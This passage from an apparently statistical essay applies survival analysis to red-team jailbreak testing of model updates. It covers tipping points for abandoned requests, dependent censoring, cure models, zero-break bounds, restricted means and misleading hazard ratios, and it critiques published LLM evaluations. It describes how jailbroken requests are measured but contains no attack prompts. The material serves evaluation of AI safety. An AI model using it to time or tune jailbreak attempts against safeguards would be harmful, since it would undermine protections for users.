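A tipping-point analysis asks how far the assumption about the missing cases can move before the conclusion changes. If a share q of the 40 stopped requests would have broken by hour 10, then

S(10) = 0.60 − 0.40q

At hour 10, the updated version's survival probability exceeds the old version's 0.50, and the update looks beneficial, only if q is below 0.25, meaning that fewer than 10 of the 40 requests whose testing ended early would have broken by then. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.40 corresponds to q = 0.5, the share that broke among the other 40 requests, which were still under test.

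With 100 requests on each version, the benefit wouldn't be statistically significant even if q were 0. With 1,000 on each in the same proportions, it would be significant only if q were below about one in seven.

Whether q is below 0.25 depends on how hard the dropped requests were to break. Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, suggest judging such an assumption against an observed rate. On the old version, 20 of the 70 requests still unbroken at hour 5 had broken by hour 10, or 29 percent. If the dropped requests had broken at that rate on the updated version, S(10) would be 0.486 and the update would look very slightly harmful. The developer would therefore have to argue that the dropped requests were harder to break than those 70, which is plausible if testers dropped them because they looked hopeless.

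People can agree on a tipping point and still disagree about what it means. Oodally and colleagues describe a trial comparing the lung cancer drug sotorasib with standard chemotherapy. In the chemotherapy group, 13 percent of patients never received their assigned drug, compared with 1.2 percent in the sotorasib group, and most of them soon withdrew. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calculated that sotorasib's advantage would no longer hold if chemotherapy patients who left early had a 55 percent lower risk than the analysis assumed. The trial's sponsor replied that this assumption was too optimistic about those patients.

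Oodally and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published curves and found that the result would change if only 5 of the about 21 patients in the chemotherapy group who left early had remained free of progression until the end. They considered such a low risk of progression unlikely for patients with few other treatments. But this assumption changed the survival curve only modestly, so they thought, as the FDA did, that the result might not be robust. They recommend deciding in advance how to choose the range of assumptions, so that nobody picks the range after seeing which assumptions change the result.

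Unlike a patient who leaves a cancer trial, an abandoned request doesn't change over time, so a red team can resume testing it later if the developer still has the same version. Testers can draw 10 of the 40 dropped requests at random and give each its missing five hours, using the original attackers' methods. If 10 or more of the 40 were breakable in that time, the chance that none of the 10 drawn would break is at most 3.5 percent. If none breaks, q is therefore very probably below the tipping point.

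### Assuming how breaking and stopping are related

An analyst can choose a middle course between assuming independence and assuming nothing by limiting how different the stopped requests can be. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, do this with a ratio ρ, the hazard of cases that have left observation divided by the hazard of those that remain. Setting ρ = 1 gives the Kaplan-Meier curve, ρ = 0 gives Peterson's upper bound, and letting ρ grow without limit gives his lower bound.

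They applied this to 167 men in a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating a heart attack as the event and a stroke or embolism as censoring. At 51 months, Peterson's bounds ran from 0.17 to 0.43. Assuming ρ was between one half and two narrowed the bounds to between 0.26 and 0.36.

The same assumption would mislead the developer in the jailbreak example. Half of the requests still under test at hour 5 survived to hour 10, so a share of about 0.5^ρ of the stopped requests would have survived:

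S(10) = 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.5^ρ

If ρ is between one half and two, S(10) is between 0.30 and 0.48, below the old version's 0.50. But if the testers were right that the 40 dropped requests could not be broken, ρ is 0 and the true S(10) is 0.60, so the narrower range would exclude the true value and make a useful update look harmful. The tipping point is ρ = 0.42, so the update helps at hour 10 if the dropped requests had a hazard more than 58 percent lower than the ones that stayed.

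However, dependence has to be strong to cause a large error. Slud and Rubinstein calculated the error for a population with five levels of risk, in which the cases least likely to die left the study soonest and 63 percent of cases were censored. Where true survival was 0.40, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 0.32. In most of their examples the error was smaller.

A copula describes the relation between T and C over their whole range. It is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one, and Zheng and Klein (1996), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*, show that if the copula is known, the data determine the survival curve. For a common family of copulas, Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give the estimator as

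S(t) = φ⁻¹(sum of φ((nᵢ − dᵢ)/N) − φ(nᵢ/N) over every jailbreak time tᵢ ≤ t)

N is the total number of cases, dᵢ and nᵢ are the usual Kaplan-Meier counts, and φ is a function that encodes the assumed dependence. When φ(u) = −log u, which represents independence, the formula reduces to the Kaplan-Meier estimator.

Analysts usually measure how strong the dependence is with Kendall's τ. For two randomly chosen requests, τ is the probability that the one that would break later would also be stopped later, minus the probability that it would be stopped earlier. Giving up early on hopeless requests makes τ negative. The table applies the formula to the example, using the Clayton copula.

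| Kendall's τ | Pairs in which the harder request is stopped first | S(10) | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | All | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| −1/3 | Two thirds | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0 | Half | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| +1/3 | One third | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| Approaching +1 | Almost none | 0.20 | −0.30 |

The Frank copula, a different family, gives 0.51 at τ = −1/3, so the strength of the dependence matters much more here than the choice of family. But the log contains no information about that strength, so picking one row of the table replaces the assumption that τ is 0 with an equally untestable one. It is better to report results for a range of τ values, as *The C-index illusion* (2026) does for hard-drive failures, with τ from 0 to 0.75. A red team should also include negative values, since they describe testers who give up on hard requests.

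Some methods can estimate τ from the data without contradicting Tsiatis, because they add assumptions that supply information missing from the log. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that covariates can make the dependence identifiable if they affect the times in a specified way, for example through proportional hazards. Deresa and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Copula Based Cox Proportional Hazards Models for Dependent Censoring*, argue that treating the copula as known is often unrealistic. They estimate its strength by assuming a Cox model for T, a standard distribution such as the Weibull for C, and a copula family. These assumptions may suit patients who leave a study at scattered times, but a red team that reviews its requests at hours 5 and 10 stops many of them at those times, and no smooth distribution fits that pattern well.

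### Where the curve ends

Even if the assumption about censoring is correct, the two versions can be compared only up to the last time at which testers could still observe unbroken cases on both. Baer and colleagues note that an analyst can always meet the requirement for continued observation by cutting the curves off early enough. The results then apply only to that shorter period.

If a survival curve never falls to one half, we can't estimate the median, but we can still put a lower limit on it. Suppose testers followed every request for ten hours, the old version's median was four hours, and the updated version's curve ended at 0.60. The updated version's median is then more than ten hours, so the difference between the medians is more than six hours, apart from sampling error, with no upper limit available from the data.

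It is tempting to read a curve that flattens out at 0.60 as evidence that the version can't be broken on 60 percent of requests. Medical researchers have models for such situations, called cure models because some patients never relapse. The standard one, as Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, present it, is

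S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t)

where p is the share of cases that will never have the event and S₀ is the survival curve of the others. Given enough time, S₀ falls to zero and the curve settles at p. If the study ends sooner, the analyst counts cases that would have had the event later as cured, and the estimate of p is usually too high.

In a constructed example, 30 percent of requests are unbreakable and the rest have a constant hazard, with a median time to jailbreak of five hours. After ten hours, a quarter of the breakable requests are still unbroken, so the survival curve is at 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, propose calling follow-up practically sufficient when, say, fewer than 1 percent of susceptible cases would have the event after the study ends. In the example, follow-up would have to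 last about 33 hours to meet that threshold.

The length of testing required can also differ between kinds of request, since a period long enough for lightly defended requests may be far too short for heavily defended ones. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out that requiring separate proof of sufficient follow-up for every group makes a statistical test overly conservative, and instead bases the decision on one carefully chosen group.

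Silva-Resende and colleagues test whether follow-up was long enough by comparing the end of the Kaplan-Meier curve with the p from a fitted cure model, and they calculate how much more follow-up is needed. This assumes the model is right about times nobody observed. Suppose half of all requests have a 30 percent chance of breaking per attempt and the other half have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The survival curve falls to 0.51 by attempt 10 and only to 0.49 by attempt 20, which looks like a plateau. A fitted cure model would probably agree that half the requests are unbreakable, and the follow-up would pass the test. Yet by attempt 3,000, only 2.5 percent of requests would still be unbroken.

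Yuen and Musta avoid a full model, but their test requires the user to name a time after which the event is almost impossible. Doctors can draw on decades of records to do this for cancer relapse, but nobody can do it for jailbreaks, because attackers keep inventing techniques. Yuen and Musta also recommend assuming that follow-up is insufficient unless the data give strong evidence that it is sufficient, since wrongly concluding that it is sufficient is the more serious mistake. For a safety update, that means describing a flat tail as a period in which few requests broke, without claiming that some share of requests will never break.

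### When nothing broke

Sometimes testers find no jailbreak on the updated version. The Kaplan-Meier curve then stays at 1, and Greenwood's formula gives a variance of zero because it sums over jailbreak times and there are none. Taken literally, this result would mean that the updated version certainly cannot be jailbroken.

An exact limit avoids this. If each of n independent requests has probability p of breaking within the budget, the chance that none breaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit is the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

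p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 0 of 60 requests broke | 4.9% |
| 0 of 20 requests broke | 13.9% |
| The only version tested stayed unbroken | 95% |

If an adverse event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, surgeons can use 3/n as the approximate upper 95% confidence limit on its probability (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

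The limit holds only if the requests are independent and testers finish all of them. If the 60 requests are 15 harmful behaviours, each worded four ways, and the wordings of a behaviour always break together, the limit is 18 percent. If testers abandoned 20 of the 60 early, then in the worst case a third of the requests could be breakable, before accounting for sampling error.

A Bayesian analysis doesn't remove the difficulty, because with so little data the answer depends on the prior, the beliefs the analyst starts with. For 0 of 20, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give 95 percent upper limits of about 13 and 9 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using whatever prior knowledge exists. For a safety update, this could be the record of earlier versions, if testers attacked them in a comparable way.

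Finding no jailbreaks on the updated version is weak evidence that the update helped if the old version was rarely jailbroken too. If 12 of 60 requests led to a jailbreak on the old version and 0 of 60 did on the updated one, the chance of such a split between two equally robust versions is about 1 in 7,500. With only four jailbreaks on the old version, the chance is 6 percent, and with five it is 3 percent.

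Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how strong the evidence from a clean result is by comparing how likely that result is under two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. For an update, the hypotheses are that it halved the old version's break rate and that it changed nothing. If the old rate was 10 percent, no breaks in 60 requests is about 26 times as likely if the update halved the rate as if it changed nothing. If the old rate was 1 percent, the ratio is only 1.4, and Kaur calculates that reaching a ratio of ten would take 458 requests without a break.

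When the case is a whole version, the 95 percent limit means that a single unbroken version is compatible with almost any chance of a break. Testers can learn more from it if they know how their attack performs on other versions. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign breaks 90 percent of weak models and 10 percent of strong ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is strong by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide equally strong evidence. But if a campaign breaks strong and weak models equally often, its failure provides no evidence that a model is strong, however high the campaign's success rate. To find out whether a campaign separates strong models from weak ones, a team must first run it on versions whose robustness is already known.

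## Summarising the delay and its uncertainty

Two adjusted curves over ten attempts contain twenty estimates, but someone deciding whether to ship an update usually wants one or two numbers. Common choices are the difference in survival at a fixed budget, the difference in restricted mean survival time, the difference in medians, and the hazard ratio. These can give quite different impressions of the same curves.

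A constructed example shows this. On the old version, half of the requests break with probability 0.5 on each attempt and the other half with probability 0.05. The update halves both probabilities. Survival is then

S₀(t) = ½ × 0.5ᵗ + ½ × 0.95ᵗ on the old version

S₁(t) = ½ × 0.75ᵗ + ½ × 0.975ᵗ on the updated version

| Summary | Old version | Updated version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share unbroken after 10 attempts | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
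| Restricted mean, limit of 10 attempts | 5.01 | 6.36 | +1.35 attempts |
| Median | Attempt 3 | Attempt 7 | +4 attempts |
| Hazard ratio from a Cox model over 10 attempts | | | 0.69 |

The survival difference is useful for decisions with a known attack budget. A developer that suspends accounts after ten suspicious attempts needs to know how many requests would get through before then, and the update keeps 12 more in every 100 unbroken. The budget has to be fixed in advance because the difference varies with the number of attempts. Here it is largest after attempt 3, at 18 percentage points.

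Restricted mean survival time is the average unbroken time up to a fixed limit τ, which equals the area under the survival curve:

RMST(τ) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1)

The difference in restricted means suits decisions about what a delay is worth. A monitoring team that needs time to notice an attack can read the 1.35 as the average number of extra attempts an attacker needs, counting no more than ten per request. Because the measure uses the whole curve, it can also be more precise than a comparison at a single point. With 200 different requests on each version, it would be 3.6 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.4 for the survival difference at attempt 10. But its size depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 50 attempts, it would be 6.1 instead of 1.35.

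A restricted mean can't be smaller than the time limit multiplied by the share of cases that reach it, so readers can use this minimum to check published figures. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, 82.45 percent of agents lasted all 20 steps, so the restricted mean should be at least 16.49. The paper reports 16.47, along with a median of about 17 steps among the agents that failed. With failures that late, the restricted mean would be well above 17, so the figures can't all measure time the same way and cover the same agents.

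The median describes how long the typical request lasts, which helps a team decide how long to run its next test. It doesn't exist if too few requests break, and the difference between two medians isn't the delay for any particular request. In the example, the medians differ by 4 attempts, but the update delays the easy requests by 2 attempts on average and the hard ones by 20.

### Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery

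Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, which Talokar and colleagues use to summarise the discovery curve D(s) = 1 − S(s), is a sum over the strategies tried:

RMJD(Sₘₐₓ) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(Sₘₐₓ)

Each term is the area of a bar one strategy wide and D(s) high, so the sum is the area under the stepped curve. If at most ten strategies are tried, a request that breaks on the third adds to eight of the bars, and a request that never breaks adds to none. A larger area is therefore worse for the developer.

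RMJD is most useful when two versions end with the same success rate. Suppose half of all requests break on each version within ten strategies. If those requests all break on the first strategy for one version and on the tenth for the other, the success rate is 50 percent for both, but RMJD is 5 for the version that breaks earlier and 0.5 for the one that breaks later.

RMJD is the counterpart of restricted mean survival time, but its sum includes the last strategy, while the RMST formula above stops one short. The conversion is therefore RMJD(10) = 11 − RMST(11). In the example with easy and hard requests, RMJD(10) falls from 5.69 to 4.22. This drop of 1.47 is slightly larger than the 1.35 in the table.

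### Why the hazard ratio drifts

As in the earlier sample-size example, the overall hazard ratio changes over time even though every request's hazard is halved, because easy requests are jailbroken sooner on the old version, leaving it with mostly hard ones. Here the ratio starts at 0.50, climbs above 1 and then falls again.

| Attempt | Hazard, old version | Hazard, updated version | Ratio | Easy requests among those still unbroken (old, updated) |
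|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 13.8% | 0.50 | 50%, 50% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 9.5% | 0.89 | 13%, 31% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 1.08 | 4%, 21% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 4.4% | 0.86 | 0.3%, 9% |

A developer who looks only at the ratio might conclude that the update wears off, or even that it weakens the model against persistent attackers.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it balances easy and hard requests only at the start. Aalen, Cook and Røysland (2015), in *Does Cox analysis of a randomized survival study yield a causal treatment effect?*, point out that only the first event comes from a randomised comparison. After that, a Cox model compares the survivors in one treatment group with those in the other. In one of their simulations, the treatment halved everyone's hazard, half the patients had a hidden risk factor that quadrupled their hazard, and 30 percent of cases were censored. The average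 Cox estimate corresponded to a hazard ratio of about 0.58, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value of 0.50 only 73 percent of the time.

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán had made the objection widely known in a 2010 commentary, "The Hazards of Hazard Ratios", using a large trial of hormone therapy. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, recount that the hazard ratio in that trial fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six. Taken at face value, the treatment first harmed patients and then protected them. Hernán's explanation was that the most susceptible women on the therapy had already had their events. (The interval around 0.70 ran from 0.42 to 1.14, so the apparent protection may also have been chance.)

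When the hazard ratio changes over time, a Cox model estimates a weighted average of it, and the weights depend on when testing stops. In the jailbreak example, the estimate is 0.57 if testers allow three attempts per request and 0.69 if they allow ten, using the simplest treatment of tied times. Two teams testing the same update on the same requests could therefore report different effects only because one allowed more attempts.

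*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) explains that people also misread hazard ratios as ratios of risk. By attempt 10 in the example, 70 percent of requests have broken on the old version and 58 percent on the updated one. That is 17 percent fewer, not the 31 percent someone might infer from the hazard ratio of 0.69. A hazard ratio also doesn't determine the absolute benefit. In a hypothetical cancer trial in the paper, the ratio is 0.5 for every patient, but treatment raises five-year survival by 5.8 percentage points for healthier patients and 14.9 points for those with other illnesses.

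### The case for keeping it

Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, reply that a hazard ratio from a randomised trial is still causal, provided that we read it as a statement about populations. A ratio of 1.08 at attempt 6 correctly describes what would happen if all requests faced one version or the other. The mistake is to treat it as the update's effect on an individual request. When the ratio is constant, it also has a simple relation to the counterfactual curves:

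hazard ratio = log S₁(t) / log S₀(t) at every t

The formula is exact in continuous time and approximate for counts of attempts. Readers can use it as a rough check on published curves. In the example, it gives a ratio of 0.46 after one attempt and 0.73 after ten, so no single ratio describes the update. But a constant overall ratio wouldn't prove that the requests are equally hard, because hidden differences can still exist, as Bartlett and colleagues note.

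The hazard ratio is also still useful for testing whether the update had any effect. If it had none, the same kinds of requests break at the same rate on both versions, so the survivors stay comparable. Aalen and colleagues consider such tests valid when the analyst uses robust standard errors.

The defenders have good evidence from medicine that the distortion can be small. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated trials in which a treatment doubled the hazard. The logarithm of the estimated hazard ratio was 38 percent too close to zero when half the patients had a hidden tenfold susceptibility and 57 percent had an event, but only 5 percent too close when one patient in forty was susceptible. They also cite a review of 27 large trials, mostly of cardiovascular disease, that found no systematic weakening of hazard ratios.

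This is less reassuring for jailbreaks, because one prompt can easily be a thousand times harder to break than another, and tests of weak models often break half the requests or more. It is more reassuring for a robust model, because in the simulations where fewer than 15 percent of patients had an event, even a tenfold difference in susceptibility moved the yearly estimates towards zero by no more than 18 percent.

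If the same requests are tested on both versions, the analyst can further improve the Cox model by stratifying it by request, much as Talokar and colleagues stratify theirs by harmful intent. This does not remove differences between attackers.

### Stretching time instead of scaling the hazard

Aalen and colleagues suggest accelerated failure time models as an alternative. These assume that the treatment multiplies the time to the event instead of the hazard:

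log T = a + b × (version) + noise

The factor exp(b) measures delay directly, so a value of 2 means that jailbreaks take twice as long on the updated version. In the simulation where the Cox intervals did badly, intervals from such a model contained the true value 94 percent of the time. Mixing easy and hard requests also distorts this factor much less than it distorts the hazard ratio. In the example, the updated version has 52 percent of requests unbroken after six attempts, compared with 49 percent after three on the old version. The updated version has 42 percent unbroken after ten attempts, compared with 40 percent after five on the old version, so the update roughly doubles the time throughout.

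*Time-To-Inconsistency* compares both kinds of model on 36,951 turns of conversation with nine language models. Its event is the first wrong answer after a correct one, not a jailbreak. The researchers kept conversations in which a language model first answered a question correctly, then challenged it up to eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?"

The Cox and accelerated models ranked which conversations would fail first about equally well, with scores of 0.86 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The accelerated models predicted probabilities more accurately, with a mean squared error of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models. The paper attributes the gap partly to violations of proportional hazards, which its tests found for abrupt changes of topic (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model).

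That gap is suspiciously large. From round 3 onwards, the Cox models had errors above 0.25, which is the error from always predicting a 50 percent chance of survival. One accelerated model had an error of 0.000 at round 8, although 52 of the 140 test conversations in the paper's monitoring experiment got through all eight challenges. Almost no genuine forecast could separate those conversations from the others so perfectly. The scoring or the covariates probably contained information about how each conversation ended, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring accelerated models.

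### Survivors and the "protective" effect of drift

The paper's most surprising result may have a similar cause. The researchers measured how far each prompt drifted in meaning from the one before and added up this drift over the conversation. Abrupt drift raised the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, while cumulative drift lowered it and, in the accelerated failure time models, lengthened the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. The researchers conclude that language models adapt as a conversation shifts, and they take the agreement between the two kinds of survival model as evidence that the effect is real.

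Cumulative drift starts at zero in round 1 and grows for as long as the conversation survives. In a constructed example where every later round adds 0.3 and drift has no effect, a conversation that fails in round 2 has a total of 0.3, and one that lasts eight rounds has 2.1. The accelerated models use one summary of drift for each whole conversation. If those summaries run up to the point of failure, long conversations will have high totals simply because they were long. Epidemiologists call a related error immortal time bias. In *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) recommend avoiding such errors by first describing the randomised trial that the analysis is meant to imitate.

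The Cox models avoid this problem because they compare conversations that have reached the same round, but selection among survivors can still make past drift look protective when nothing has adapted. In another constructed example, half of the conversations are fragile, with a 50 percent chance of failing in a high-drift round and a 10 percent chance in a low-drift round. The rest are sturdy, with chances of 5 and 1 percent. After one high-drift round, 34 percent of the survivors are fragile, compared with 48 percent after a low-drift round. If the next round has low drift for everyone, the hazard is 4.1 percent for conversations with high past drift and 5.3 percent for the others.

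Selection could therefore explain the result in both kinds of model, though we can't tell from the published figures whether it does. Another of the paper's findings points the opposite way: conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, against at least 7.8 for the low-drift group. Randomly assigning conversations to smooth or abrupt sequences of challenges, and comparing all of them from the first round, would settle whether selection explains the result.

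### Requests are many, versions are few

The standard errors in *Time-To-Inconsistency* account for correlation between turns in the same conversation, but not between conversations with the same language model. That is enough for conclusions about the nine models studied, but the effective sample size for conclusions about language models in general is closer to nine models than to 36,951 turns.

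An evaluation of one update has this problem in an extreme form. All requests tested on a version share its quirks, such as an accident of the training run that left it weak against one style of attack. The design effect measures how much this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests per version, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests on the same version. With 60 requests and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95. For a claim about versions in general, the 60 requests therefore provide about as much information as 60/3.95 ≈ 15 independent ones. More requests per version would add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

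If about half of all requests survive, even a correlation of 0.05 means that survival varies between versions with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Two versions with the same amount of refusal training would typically differ by about that much or more, so quirks of the individual versions alone could produce the 12-point gain in the first example.

One old and one updated version are not enough to estimate ρ, just as one measurement is not enough to estimate spread. A developer could estimate ρ by repeating the training with different random seeds. Under the same assumptions, testing five copies of each version with 60 requests per copy would reduce the standard error of the survival difference from about 18 points to 8. This would still capture only the chance variation between training runs, because all five updated copies would receive the same update.

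Resampling makes the choice of level explicit. To get an interval for this particular update, the analyst draws harmful behaviours at random with replacement, keeping all wordings of a behaviour and its results on both versions together. The analyst then recomputes the adjusted curves and the summary, including any weights, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. (If the same few attackers handled many requests, their results are related too, and the resampling has to reflect that.)

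To make a claim about updates in general, the analyst has to resample pairs of old and updated versions. With only one pair, every resample contains the same two versions, so the resulting interval leaves out the variation between versions. With four or five pairs, the interval will usually be too narrow.

### Intervals for a whole curve

Near the top of a survival curve, the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors can extend above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If 2 of 60 requests break, survival S is 0.967 and the interval runs from 0.92 to 1.01. Talokar and colleagues avoid this by computing their intervals for log(−log S) and converting back, which here gives 0.87 to 0.99.

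These intervals are pointwise, so each has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at its own attempt. The chance that all ten intervals on a ten-attempt curve contain their true values is lower. It would be 60 percent if the estimates were independent, but it is higher than that in practice because they share data. Pointwise intervals are fine if the team named one budget in advance. A team that searches the curve for the largest gap needs a simultaneous band, which has a 95 percent chance of containing the entire true curve.

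The same resamples can supply one. For each resample, the analyst finds the attempt at which the difference between the versions is furthest from the original estimate, measured in standard errors, and records that distance. The band is then

Δ(t) ± c × (standard error at t)

where c is the value that 95 percent of the recorded distances stay below. For ten attempts, c will usually lie between 1.96 and about 2.8.

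### A reporting template

The entries below use the example with easy and hard requests, assuming 200 different requests on each version. The other details are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Build 14 and build 15, with identical filters |
| Event and clock | First harmful answer confirmed by a person, counted in attempts |
| Attackers and requests | One automated attacker, with requests weighted to match March traffic |
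| Stopping | All requests followed to a jailbreak or ten attempts, none abandoned |
| Main result, chosen in advance | Unbroken after ten attempts: 0.30 and 0.42, difference 0.12 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.21) |
| Average delay | 1.35 attempts within the first ten (0.6 to 2.1) |
| Medians | Attempt 3 and attempt 7 |
| Hazard ratio | 0.69 over ten attempts, not constant, used only as a test |
| Curves | Both versions, with numbers at risk and a simultaneous band for the difference |
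| If requests were abandoned | The range of effects without assumptions about them, and the tipping point |
| Scope of the claim | This update only, with variation between versions not estimated |
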